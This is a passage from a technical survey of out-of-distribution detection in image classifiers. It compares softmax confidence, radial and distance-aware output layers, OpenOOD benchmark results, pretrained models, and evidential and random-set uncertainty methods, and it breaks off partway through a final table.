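An unfamiliar photograph doesn't have to produce large scores, so this advantage may not apply to it. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) argue that softmax confidence detects unfamiliar inputs moderately well, even though it fails far from the data, because the network's decision boundaries are close to optimal and its deep layers have a filtering effect. On this account, the hidden layers often help lower confidence on unfamiliar images, whereas Vagel suspects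 that they raise it. If an unfamiliar photograph produces weak features, as Rocha and colleagues describe, its scores may stay too small to trigger radial softmax's fallback.

Radial softmax is unlikely to match ACET on images optimised for high confidence, which ACET trains a network to resist. To defeat radial softmax, an optimiser only has to find an image that brings one class score close to zero and leaves the others far from it. If a class's score is −5 for one noise image and 5 for another, it must pass through zero somewhere on the line between them. Vagel did not test radial softmax on noise of any kind.

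### Comparisons on the same network

Radial softmax isn't the strongest output-layer method. Herta and Voigt proposed a radial replacement for the softmax a year before the thesis, in *Radial Prediction Layers* (2019), and they report that it behaved as intended on ImageNet. IsoMax, which uses distances to prototypes, came much closer to ACET when classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 were tested on house numbers, with an FPR@95 of 23.0% against ACET's 11.8%. It also needs no noise images. With classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, however, the FPR@95 was 76.6% for IsoMax and 34.5% for ACET. The networks differed, so these figures are only a rough guide.

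Liu and colleagues made a more direct comparison in their tests of SNGP, where they changed the output layer and the hidden layers of the same network separately. The Gaussian process output layer alone helped at least as much as spectral normalisation of the hidden layers alone, and the two together did best.

A later paper on the method, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), argues that both parts are needed. But it says that strictly preserving distance is impossible in practice and probably undesirable, because networks usually compress their inputs into fewer dimensions. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* also credits the combination of the two parts.

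More recent evidence casts doubt on the benefit of constraining the hidden layers. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with and without spectral normalisation and averaged five runs of each. In an otherwise ordinary network, spectral normalisation changed the AUROC on house numbers from 0.945 to 0.941 and left it at 0.884 on CIFAR-100. It also made little difference to the paper's own last-layer method. Liu and colleagues had found a large gain from spectral normalisation on house numbers, but with a different network and metric. The 2024 paper concludes that engineers can reasonably add uncertainty methods to pretrained residual networks that lack spectral normalisation.

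Newer applications often change the hidden layers and the output layer together. *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-18, Monte Carlo dropout and SNGP on medical images, including white blood cells and amyloid plaques. The ordinary network and dropout remained overconfident on unfamiliar images, while SNGP spread its probabilities more evenly. The comparison didn't include a version that changes only the output layer, so it doesn't show whether the hidden layers needed changing.

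## Whether the gains hold on larger benchmarks and pretrained models

Researchers first showed that most of these methods worked on small images, using tests they had designed themselves. When other researchers retrained ACET, most of its advantage disappeared. Shared benchmarks allow a fairer comparison because one team runs many methods on the same networks and images.

### One protocol for about forty methods

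*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods on four sets of familiar images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K. It divided the unfamiliar datasets into near and far OOD. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the near datasets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show objects, and the far ones contain digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied to divide datasets this way, so Zhang and colleagues grouped its unfamiliar datasets by how badly existing detectors did on them. Near OOD inputs for ImageNet are therefore harder to detect partly by definition.

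The protocol excludes test classes from the unfamiliar validation images used to adjust a method's settings and from any outliers used in training. In OpenOOD's first version, some test classes also appeared among the training outliers, which turned detection into ordinary classification.

The table gives AUROC for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K. The nearest-neighbour score, ReAct and ASH work on an already trained network, while the methods in the last three rows change the training.

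| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Nearest-neighbour score | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ReAct | 0.871 | 0.904 | 0.774 | 0.937 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |
| LogitNorm | 0.923 | 0.967 | 0.746 | 0.915 |
| Learned confidence output | 0.898 | 0.929 | 0.707 | 0.839 |
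| Outlier exposure | 0.948 | 0.960 | not tested | not tested |

The training methods did best on CIFAR-10, but the order reversed on ImageNet-1K, where ASH, the worst method in the table on CIFAR-10, came first. DeVries and Taylor's learned confidence output did worse than softmax confidence on both kinds of ImageNet input, and on CIFAR-100 it scored far lower, at 0.716 against 0.803 for near inputs. The figures for softmax confidence and LogitNorm, which normalises the class scores during training, match those in Ding and colleagues' comparison to three decimals, so the two comparisons shouldn't count as independent evidence.

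Outlier exposure, which trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on example outliers, raised the near AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.803 to 0.883. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the outliers and one of the near test sets, even though the two share no classes. On far inputs its AUROC was 0.814, lower than the 0.824 achieved by the nearest-neighbour score. On ImageNet-200 it lowered the far AUROC from 0.901 to 0.890. These gains are much less general than those Hendrycks and colleagues reported with a larger and more varied collection of outliers.

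### Accuracy and cost

Most training methods lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Outlier exposure, for example, reduced it from 95.1% to 94.6% on CIFAR-10. Some methods reduced it more. G-ODIN, a relative of ODIN that requires retraining, raised the far AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.778 to 0.857 but lowered accuracy from 77.3% to 74.5%. UDG, which trains on outlier data, reduced accuracy on ImageNet-200 from 86.4% to 68.1%.

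The training methods needed 100 passes through the data on the smaller benchmarks. For methods with no official ImageNet-1K version, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an existing network for 30 passes. They didn't have enough computing power to run VOS and two other methods on ImageNet-1K. They suggest that training methods may need larger models or longer training at this scale, so the ImageNet results could understate what these methods can do.

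Post-hoc methods need no retraining, but some are slow at prediction. In Zhang and colleagues' timings, several, including the nearest-neighbour score and ASH, could take orders of magnitude longer than softmax confidence.

AugMix, which trains a network on randomly altered and blended copies of the training images, combined well with post-hoc scores, although it was not designed for OOD detection. On ImageNet-1K, it raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC from 0.782 to 0.822, the best result in the benchmark, and accuracy from 76.2% to 77.6%.

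All of these tests use familiar images of normal quality. Zhang and colleagues also added blurred, noisy and artistic versions of familiar classes, which a detector should still accept. The near AUROC of softmax confidence on ImageNet-1K then fell from 0.760 to 0.608, and that of most other methods fell by more than 0.10. The detectors often flag a familiar class as new when only the style of the image has changed.

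### Results since version 1.5

In January 2026, the leaderboard page, OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), still presented version 1.5, with six benchmarks and 40 methods. Newer papers add their own results to it. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed a post-hoc score called FOLD. It divides the feature $h$ by $\lVert h\rVert^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, and then measures how sharply the logarithm of the softmax denominator curves around the result. Written out, the score is

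$$S=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\,\lVert w_k-\bar w\rVert^2,\qquad \bar w=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k w_k,$$

where $w_k$ are the output weights of class $k$ and $p_k$ its softmax probability for the shortened feature. The score is zero if one class has all the probability. It is high if the probability is spread over classes with very different weights, which counts as a sign of an unfamiliar input.

With $\alpha$ set manually, the version of FOLD that also uses ReAct averaged an AUROC of 0.879 over the four benchmarks, compared with 0.863 for ReAct alone, the best earlier method. On ImageNet-1K, however, ASH was slightly better than the best version of FOLD (0.887 against 0.883). When Park and colleagues chose $\alpha$ automatically from familiar images, all three versions of FOLD averaged about 0.862, so the overall advantage over ReAct disappeared.

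FOLD can also fail far from the data. On ImageNet, Park and colleagues favour $\alpha$ of about 0.2, which changes a feature's length from $r$ to $r^{0.8}$. That length still grows without limit, so by Hein and colleagues' argument the softmax becomes certain and the score falls to zero, the value for the most familiar inputs. Setting $\alpha=1$ would prevent this by giving every feature the same length, but on ImageNet-200 it cut the AUROC from 0.887 to 0.622. OpenOOD has no inputs that far away, so this weakness does not affect its rankings.

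### How the best score depends on the network

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (November 2025), Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested whether the ranking of warning scores depends on how a network was built and trained. They compared 22 scores on two main types of network: a convolutional network (VGG-13) trained from scratch, and a vision transformer (which processes an image as a sequence of patches) fine-tuned from pretrained weights. The familiar images came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broader classes, and Tiny ImageNet.

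They trained VGG-13 in three ways: with cross-entropy and a separate confidence output, with DeVries and Taylor's hints, and with Deep Gamblers, a loss that lets the network assign some probability to abstaining instead of choosing a class. They trained each combination of network type and training method from five random starts. They sorted the unfamiliar datasets into near, mid and far groups by their distance from the familiar images in the feature space of CLIP, a model trained on image-text pairs.

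They ranked all 22 scores within each test condition and applied the Friedman test, which checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. Where the ranks differed that much, they used Conover's test to compare the scores in pairs and find those statistically indistinguishable from the top-ranked one. The rankings are based on the risk of undetected errors as the classifier accepts more inputs, with separate tests for unfamiliar images and for mistakes on familiar ones.

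| Task | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on familiar images | Scores based on probabilities | Scores based on probabilities |
| Near OOD | Energy and highest class score | No consistent winner |
| Mid OOD | Energy, and distances to class centres and boundaries | Mostly errors in reconstructing the feature |
| Far OOD | Distances to class centres and boundaries, and a nearest-neighbour method | Mostly the part of the feature outside the usual directions |

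VGG-13 showed broadly the same pattern under all three training methods, although which scores did best varied somewhat. With Deep Gamblers, for example, the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the features vary, was also among the best for far inputs. Results differed more between the two types of network, but that difference can't be attributed to architecture alone, because only the transformer had been pretrained.

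Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate the rankings to neural collapse, in which the features of each class shrink towards one point and the output weights line up with the class centres. VGG-13 was much more collapsed than the transformer. A predictor given only eight measurements of collapse could identify good scores for a new ResNet-18. It reduced the average shortfall from the ideal choice by 55% to 80% compared with always using the best single score. But on 47 ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers, choosing scores at random worked about as well, so engineers cannot yet rely on the predictor for large networks.

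A post-hoc method that works well on one architecture can do worse than chance on another. In *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), ASH had an average AUROC of 0.887 with a ResNet-50 across five unfamiliar datasets on OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K benchmark, but only 0.454 with a Swin-T transformer. The average AUROC for softmax confidence barely changed, at 0.816 with ResNet-50 and 0.825 with Swin-T. Krumpl and colleagues found that the best score also varies between training procedures for a single architecture, so a ranking from one pretrained network is a poor basis for choosing a score for another.

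### Familiar objects among the outliers

Some test images labeled unfamiliar actually show familiar objects. If 10% of them do, even a perfect detector will have an AUROC of about 0.95 instead of 1 and an FPR@95 of about 9.5% instead of zero, because it will treat those images as familiar. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because they overlapped with the CIFAR classes.

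The reverse error also occurs, with some images in ImageNet's own validation set showing objects outside its thousand classes. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) examined 2,597 validation images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any class. Two annotators judged each image separately, using a reverse image search, a description from a language model and pictures of similar classes. A third joined them when they disagreed. The annotators found 655 images of identifiable objects outside the thousand classes, such as a Denison barb labelled as an electric ray. Another 962 did contain an ImageNet object, and the annotators could not decide about the remaining 980.

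The 655 images make up only 1.3% of the validation set, but FPR@95 is measured at the threshold where a detector rejects just 5% of the supposedly familiar images. If a detector correctly rejects all 655, they account for about a quarter of those rejections.

People can miss familiar objects when they check images. The relabelling project had marked 474 of the images as belonging to no ImageNet class, but Rozumnyi and colleagues found a valid ImageNet object in 197 of them.

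### Recognising the dataset instead of the novelty

A detector can also score well by learning what a particular test dataset looks like. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured this for detectors fitted to a trained network's features using some unfamiliar images. Researchers usually test such a detector on new images from the same unfamiliar dataset they used to fit it. Lee and Kang also left one dataset out, fitted the detector on the others, and tested it on the one they had left out.

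As a baseline they used a score that needs no fitting. Let $d_c$ be the squared distance from a feature to the centre of class $c$, after rescaling by the features' covariance. The score is

$$\log\min_c d_c-\log\operatorname{Var}_c(d_c).$$

It is high when the feature is far from every class centre and about equally far from all of them. The table gives AUROC, averaged over 11 networks for ImageNet and six architectures for CIFAR-100.

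| Detector | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, new dataset | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no fitting | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| Linear fit to 13 summary measures | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| Linear fit to the whole feature | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

About three-quarters of the ImageNet gain from fitting the whole feature disappeared on a new dataset. On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector did worse than the baseline. Lee and colleagues' classifier had the same fault. It learned to recognise house numbers as unfamiliar, but not other unfamiliar images.

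This casts doubt on detectors with many fitted parameters if their designers test them only on the datasets used for fitting. It doesn't invalidate OpenOOD's practice of tuning a method on separate validation images, since Lee and Kang found no inflation when they tuned a single constant that way.

### What pretraining adds

In an early test of large pretrained models, Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary vision transformer with CLIP and DINOv2, all of the same base size. CLIP classified images by comparing them with the class names. DINOv2, which was pretrained on a large collection of unlabeled images, received a new linear output layer trained on ImageNet. With two simple warning scores, DINOv2 detected both near and far inputs better than the ordinary transformer, and it was also more accurate. CLIP improved detection of far inputs, but its results on near inputs were inconclusive.

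A harder test uses 655 unfamiliar images that the people who built ImageNet had mistaken for familiar classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried 21 post-hoc scores on eight classifiers and picked the best score for each. ResNet-50, trained only on ImageNet-1K, accepted 80.2% of the unfamiliar images at the 95% threshold. DINOv3-7B, a far larger model pretrained without labels, accepted 64.4%. For these two models, the best score was only two to three points better than the second-best, so changing the model helped much more than choosing between two good scores. But DINOv3 also differs from ResNet-50 in size, architecture and training data, so pretraining may not explain the whole gain.

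Image-text models did poorly on this test when they had only the ImageNet class names to compare images with. For one of these eight models, even the best of seven scores accepted 87.0% of the unfamiliar images. No combination of model and detector in the study accepted fewer than 51%.

These studies don't establish whether pretraining helps more than specialised training, because they did not apply methods such as outlier exposure or distance-preserving layers to the same pretrained networks. They do show that a strong pretrained model with a simple score can outperform an ordinary classifier with the same score. Neither pretraining nor the tested scores solved the hardest near-OOD cases.

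### Whether the unfamiliar classes were really new

A classifier's pretraining data can include classes that are not among its final outputs. Five of the eight classifiers in Rozumnyi and colleagues' study had trained on the labels of ImageNet-21K, which has many more classes than ImageNet-1K. OpenOOD's near dataset SSB-hard takes its 980 classes from ImageNet-21K. A network that has already learned to distinguish these classes has an advantage over a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-1K.

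That advantage is useful if pretraining also covered the unfamiliar inputs a classifier later receives. But an engineer can infer little from a good result on SSB-hard about how the classifier will handle objects missing from its pretraining data. The uncertainty is greater for models trained on huge web collections, because it is difficult to check which objects those collections contain.

*OODBench* (2026) uses evidence about training data and model behaviour to try to show that its test images are unfamiliar to models that process images and text. For instance, if 49 of 50 models treat an example as unfamiliar, the paper estimates that at least 89% of comparable models would too. The behavioural evidence is weaker than a search of the training data, because a model can fail on an object that appeared often in its training images. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) combines images from web searches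 with generated ones. A newly generated image can't have been in earlier training data, though the object it shows may have been.

### Pathology slides

One practical use of a pretrained model is in pathology. A classifier that distinguishes two common types of lung cancer has to label a slide of a rare disease as one of the two. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector called ZIO, developed to send such slides to a person instead.

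ZIO uses existing models trained on pathology images and text, and does not retrain them. For each diagnosis $c$, it computes a vector $v_c$ from a single example slide and a vector $t_c$ from written descriptions of the disease. It averages the two and rescales the result to length 1, which gives a prototype $w_c$. For a new slide with the vector $z$, also of length 1, the score is

$$s=\max_c\langle z,w_c\rangle.$$

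A low score marks the slide as unfamiliar. There is no softmax, so a slide can be unlike every diagnosis at once.

A digital slide contains billions of pixels, and the tumour may fill only a small part of it. ZIO therefore has a second version for models that process small patches. This version uses the written description to find the ten most relevant patches of the example slide and builds the prototype from them.

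Kahya and colleagues tested ZIO on more than 14,700 slides from five independent consortia. The unfamiliar slides ranged from far OOD to what they call very near OOD, and included rare diseases. They repeated the tests with 30 random choices of example slides. They report that ZIO consistently outperformed 40 other detection methods, as well as prototypes made from images or text alone.

Kahya and colleagues gave every method features from the same pretrained models, which is a strength of the comparison. But for most methods other than ZIO, they trained a ResNet-18 on those features because researchers had designed most of the methods for such networks, although they note that pathologists' software commonly uses simpler classifiers. ZIO also used written disease descriptions, which a classifier trained only on slides does not. The result is therefore stronger evidence for combining image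 and text information in pathology than for any general claim about the 40 methods.

### What the common benchmarks leave out

OpenOOD's main results do not include any network with tent, tanh, Matérn or sine units. The closest methods it compares, ReAct (which caps large activations after training) and ASH, keep the network's original activation functions. The other large comparisons in this section also mostly test warning scores on existing networks. Testing a new activation function on a large pretrained model would usually mean repeating the pretraining, which takes far more computation than calculating another score. The rankings therefore provide no evidence about how well the missing activation functions would work.

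The main OpenOOD table also has no results for radial softmax, IsoMax, Bayesian last layers, CEDA, ACET, DUQ, SNGP or DDU. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left out methods based on generative models, including density models of images. They write that these methods had not been shown to work at ImageNet's scale and were generally less competitive, but the benchmark doesn't test that judgement.

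OpenOOD's metrics, such as AUROC and FPR@95, measure only ranking, so lowering confidence without changing the ranking does not improve a method's score. The benchmark also has no images altered by an attacker to raise confidence, and no inputs scaled far beyond the valid range. CCU and ProoD offer guarantees for such inputs, so even if OpenOOD included these two methods, its standard tests would not measure their main advantage.

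## What a classifier should report about an unfamiliar input

Researchers disagree about which probabilities a classifier should give for an unfamiliar input, and benchmarks that measure only ranking can't resolve the disagreement. Hein and colleagues want equal probabilities for all classes. Vagel wants the class proportions of the training data. Others want a separate signal that the input is unfamiliar, whatever the class probabilities are. The first two targets are the same when all classes are equally common, as in CIFAR-10, so researchers can't distinguish them in many image experiments.

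### Two fallbacks for a medical classifier

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on scans of patients, 90% of them healthy and 10% ill, and then gives it a scan from a new machine whose images look nothing like the old ones. Hein and colleagues' ideal answer is 50% healthy and 50% ill, while Vagel's is 90% healthy and 10% ill. Vagel's answer matches the proportions in the training data because the new scan gives the classifier no information about the patient. Mean maximum confidence would count the 90% as a bad failure, even though it is the answer Vagel intends.

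The better fallback depends on the new patients. The table shows the average cross-entropy loss if the classifier gives all of them the same answer.

| Share of new patients who are healthy | Loss with 50–50 | Loss with 90–10 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.693 | 0.325 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 1.204 |
| 10% | 0.693 | 2.083 |

Reporting the class proportions gives a lower loss than reporting equal probabilities if illness is as rare among the new patients as among the old. It gives a much higher loss if the new machine is in a ward for the seriously ill. Equal probabilities have the smallest worst-case loss, which is why they appear in the formula that Liu and colleagues derived for SNGP. But they depend on how the engineer lists the classes. If the hospital replaces "ill" with nine separate diseases, equal probabilities raise the reported chance of illness from 50% to 90%, although nobody has learned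 anything new about the patient.

The fallback can also determine who gets treated. Suppose a hospital treats everyone with more than a 20% chance of illness. If the classifier reports a 50% chance for every unreadable scan, the hospital will treat all of those patients, and if it reports 10%, the hospital will send them all home. A doctor would probably rather be told that the scan is unreadable.

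With the 90–10 fallback, low confidence no longer indicates an unfamiliar input either. A familiar scan that shows a 70% chance of illness gets a confidence of 70%, so a threshold of 80% rejects it and accepts the unreadable scan, which gets 90%. The engineer could instead flag answers close to 90–10, but that would also flag familiar scans that show an average risk.

### Two scans with the same probabilities

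Equal probabilities have a similar problem. Suppose 1,000 training scans show a certain faint shadow, and half of those patients were ill. The right answer for another such scan is 50–50. Under Hein and colleagues' rule, an unreadable scan also gets 50–50. Confidence, entropy and any other score computed from the probabilities alone are therefore the same for both scans.

The two scans need different responses. The patient with the shadow needs another kind of test, because more scans like this one would not make the answer clearer. The unreadable scan needs a person to look at it, and training the classifier on scans from the new machine could help. Researchers call the uncertainty about the shadow aleatoric, meaning it comes from overlap between the classes, and the uncertainty about the unreadable scan epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of knowledge.

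### A distribution over probabilities

One remedy is to output a distribution over class probabilities. Prior networks, which Malinin and Gales proposed in 2018, and evidential deep learning both use a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter $\alpha_k$ for each class. The average probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k/A$, where $A=\sum_k\alpha_k$. The larger $A$ is, the more tightly the distribution concentrates around these averages.

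| Scan | $\alpha$ for healthy, ill | Average chance of being healthy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly healthy | 99, 1 | 99% | 1.0% |
| Faint shadow | 500, 500 | 50% | 1.6% |
| Unreadable, equal probabilities | 1, 1 | 50% | 28.9% |
| Unreadable, class proportions | 1.8, 0.2 | 90% | 17.3% |

The standard deviation now distinguishes the shadow from the unreadable scan. The choice of fallback also matters less, because the classifier can report 90–10 and still indicate, with a large standard deviation, that it has almost no information about this patient.

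The two methods differ in how they learn $A$. A prior network trains on both familiar examples and outliers. Its target is a concentrated distribution for familiar inputs and a flat one, with every $\alpha_k=1$, for outliers, so it depends on its outliers much as outlier exposure does. Evidential learning can be trained without outliers. The network outputs evidence $e_k\ge0$ for each class, sets $\alpha_k=1+e_k$ and reports $K/A$ as its ignorance, which is 1 when there is no evidence for any class.

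Neither output by itself prevents high confidence far from the training data. If a ReLU network computes the evidence from its class scores, and one score rises without limit as the input moves along a ray, the evidence for that class also rises and the reported ignorance falls to zero. Grefsrud and colleagues also found that the uncertainty estimates from evidential learning were unreliable far from the data.

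### Why the training data do not fix the ignorance

A more basic objection is that the training labels say which class is correct but never how ignorant the network ought to be. A short calculation shows the consequence. Take one common form of evidential training, which averages the cross-entropy over the Dirichlet distribution $q$ and adds a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, for moving away from the flat distribution:

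$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[-\sum_k t_k\log p_k\Big]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big).$$

Here $t_k$ is the true probability of class $k$ for the input. If the network is flexible enough to choose $q$ separately for every input, the loss is smallest at

$$\alpha_k=1+\frac{t_k}{\lambda},\qquad A=K+\frac1\lambda.$$

The total $A$ depends on the number of classes and on $\lambda$, which the engineer chooses, but not on the number of examples. With two classes and $\lambda=0.1$, it is 12 whether a kind of scan appears ten times in the training data or 10,000 times. Without the penalty, the best distribution is infinitely concentrated in both cases. The loss doesn't constrain the output for inputs unlike any training example, so the reported ignorance there depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. Training on outliers provides a target for such inputs, but the engineer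 has to choose the outliers.

Another option is to deduce the ignorance instead of training the network to output it. Many different weights fit the training data equally well, and the classifier is ignorant where they disagree. An ensemble samples a few such sets of weights. For small changes there is also a formula. Let $J(x)$ hold the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to all its weights. A change $v$ in the weights then changes the output by about $J(x)v$, and if $J(x_i)v=0$ for every training input $x_i$, the fit stays the same. Drawing $v$ at random from these free directions, with variance 1 in each, gives the output a total variance of

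$$\lVert J(x)\rVert^2-\lVert J(x)U\rVert^2,$$

where the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the directions that the training data do fix.

If a model computes a single score $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and $x_2$ is zero in all its training data, the data determine $w_1$ but not $w_2$. If $w_2$ has variance 1, the score's variance is zero for the input (1, 0) and a million for (1, 1000), and more examples with $x_2=0$ don't change either value. In a deep network, $J$ includes the weights of the early layers, so two inputs can have different variances even if feature collapse has made their final features identical.

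The training data determine how inputs rank by uncertainty but not the level of uncertainty, because doubling the variance assumed for the free directions doubles the uncertainty on every input. Each new kind of training example can also remove a free direction, and once none are left, the formula gives zero uncertainty for all inputs.

### Belief in sets of classes

*Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Oxford Brookes University, represents ignorance with random sets. A random-set network can assign probability, called mass, to a set of classes without dividing it among the members. In the thesis's example, a cloak hides faces 1 and 2 of a fair die. Each visible face gets a mass of 1/6 and the set {1, 2} gets 2/6, so an observer can give face 1 any probability from 0 to 1/3.

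In general, the mass $m(B)$ on each set $B$ gives a lower and an upper limit for the probability of class $c$:

$$m(\{c\})\;\le\;P(c)\;\le\;\sum_{B\ni c}m(B).$$

For the faint shadow, a mass of 0.5 on {healthy} and 0.5 on {ill} sets the lower and upper limits on the probability of illness both to 50%. For the unreadable scan, a mass of 1 on {healthy, ill} allows any probability from 0 to 100%. When someone needs a single number, the network divides each mass equally among the members of its set, which gives a 50% probability of illness for both scans.

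Ten classes can form 1,013 sets of two or more, so Manchingal uses Gaussian clusters of the classes to select fewer sets, 20 in one CIFAR-10 experiment. She reports that her classifier is more robust and better at detecting unfamiliar inputs than traditional approaches. When a handwritten 3 was rotated, uncertainty stayed low up to 30 degrees in either direction and was high beyond that. She also compared six methods on CIFAR-10, including evidential learning and ensembles. Entropy was closely related to confidence, but non-specificity, which measures how much mass lies on larger sets, was almost unrelated to it.

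The signal is unrelated to the confidence, which is encouraging because a separate signal should not simply repeat it. But random numbers would also be unrelated to the confidence, so the detection tests are better evidence that the signal tracks unfamiliarity. The objection to evidential learning also applies here. Each training picture is labelled with a single class, so the network never trains on an input for which all the mass belongs on a set of several classes.

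### The charge that detectors answer the wrong question

In a July 2025 paper, Li and colleagues make the broader criticism that neither confidence-based nor feature-based scores measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. Confidence-based scores measure whether the network is unsure which familiar label to assign, and feature-based scores measure whether the input's features are far from those seen in training. Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment to the scores can fix this mismatch.

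Confidence can be low on familiar inputs and high on unfamiliar ones. Some ImageNet photographs contain several objects and so have more than one correct label. Networks have low confidence on these familiar photographs, and confidence-based scores separated them from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks were also as confident on striped textures as on familiar photographs. Across 14 ImageNet models, confidence-based scores accepted on average more than 60% of unfamiliar images at the 95% threshold. The problem also occurs with text. A language model that was 96.3% accurate at judging whether one sentence follows from another accepted over 92% of the examples from each of two other datasets.

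Li and colleagues tested how well features separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs by training a linear classifier on the features of both, which no real detector could do, and testing it on new examples. Even this "oracle" made errors on difficult datasets, and they treat those errors as a limit for any feature-based score. In a second experiment, they kept only those main directions of variation in the features that best separated a given unfamiliar dataset from the familiar data. This raised the AUROC of a standard distance score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped most with one dataset made detection worse on others, so an engineer can't choose them without knowing which unfamiliar inputs will arrive.

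They also reject most of the proposed repairs:

- **Outlier exposure** lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by over 10% on altered pictures of familiar classes, which it should still have recognised.
- **An extra class** for unfamiliar inputs worked only for inputs similar to its examples. A classifier for keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters and mice.
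- **A Bayesian last layer** became worse at detection as the familiar training data grew, because the range of plausible weights shrank.
- **Larger models** helped slowly. The largest version of DINOv2 still had an oracle error of over 5% on a difficult set of near OOD images.

Density models do no better in their analysis, because a model that describes the familiar data more accurately can be worse at detecting unfamiliar data. In their example, familiar numbers follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones a Gaussian with mean 2, both with variance 1. Ranking the numbers by their density under the correct model, centred at 0, gives an AUROC of 0.855. A badly wrong model centred far below zero gives 0.921, because its density falls as the numbers increase, and the unfamiliar numbers tend to be larger.

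This example also suggests the best reply to Li and colleagues. The wrong model does better only because we know where the unfamiliar numbers lie. If their mean were −2, it would rank most of them as more familiar than the familiar ones. Li and colleagues want methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, but by Bayes' rule such methods must assume something about that distribution, as every other detector does. Their criticism shows that the usual assumptions sometimes fail badly, but an imperfect signal can still be useful.

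Their argument against Bayesian methods is also too general. They reason that unlimited familiar data would determine the weights exactly, so epistemic uncertainty would disappear while unfamiliar inputs still existed. In the example with $x_2$, however, even unlimited familiar data would not determine $w_2$. The argument holds when the familiar data vary in every direction the model can use, a condition that may be nearly met for a last layer trained on many examples.

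### How much plain confidence is worth

Pearce and colleagues partially defended softmax confidence in 2021. They found that it achieved AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.99 in common tests, and that methods designed to capture uncertainty typically added only 0.01 to 0.05. They attribute this to two properties of trained networks.

The first is the arrangement of the output weights. In trained networks, the classes' weight vectors have similar lengths and almost evenly spread directions, which leaves a large low-confidence region between the classes. Pearce and colleagues tested whether this matters by fixing the weights in various arrangements and training the rest of a small network on three kinds of digit. Accuracy was about 99.5% with every arrangement, but only the evenly spread weights and ordinary trainable ones gave a high AUROC when the unfamiliar inputs were pictures of clothing.

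The other property is that deep layers filter out whatever doesn't help to distinguish the classes. An unfamiliar picture usually lacks the patterns that the filters respond to, so its feature $z$ is short, or combines patterns in an unusual way and points away from every class. With evenly spread output weights of length 1, and some further simplification, the confidence is

$$\frac{1}{1+(K-1)\exp\!\left(-\lVert z\rVert\Big(\frac{1}{K-1}+\cos\theta\Big)\right)},$$

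where $\theta$ is the angle between the feature and the nearest class's weights. For ten classes, a feature of length 10 with $\cos\theta=0.9$ gives 99.96%. Halving the length lowers this to 94.6%, and also reducing $\cos\theta$ to 0.5 lowers it to 70.2%. To check the filtering, the researchers gave a digit classifier more than 100 million random black-and-white patterns. The patterns with the highest confidence were noisy but had features that resembled digits.

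They also reply to Hein and colleagues. Multiplying an input by a large number is the obvious way to make an outlier in two dimensions, but doing this to an image of a digit brightens the ink, and the result is arguably still a digit. This is a fair point about images, though it applies less to medical records.

Pearce and colleagues studied why confidence sometimes fails by training a ResNet-18 on each of five datasets and using the other four as unfamiliar data. They compared entropy with a density model of the features. Where the density model did better, they attributed the difference to the softmax, which can give high confidence far from the training features or fail to separate ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. They attributed the remaining errors to overlap between the features of familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

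| Training data | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, feature density | Loss due to softmax | Loss due to overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.963 | 0.995 | 0.032 | 0.005 |
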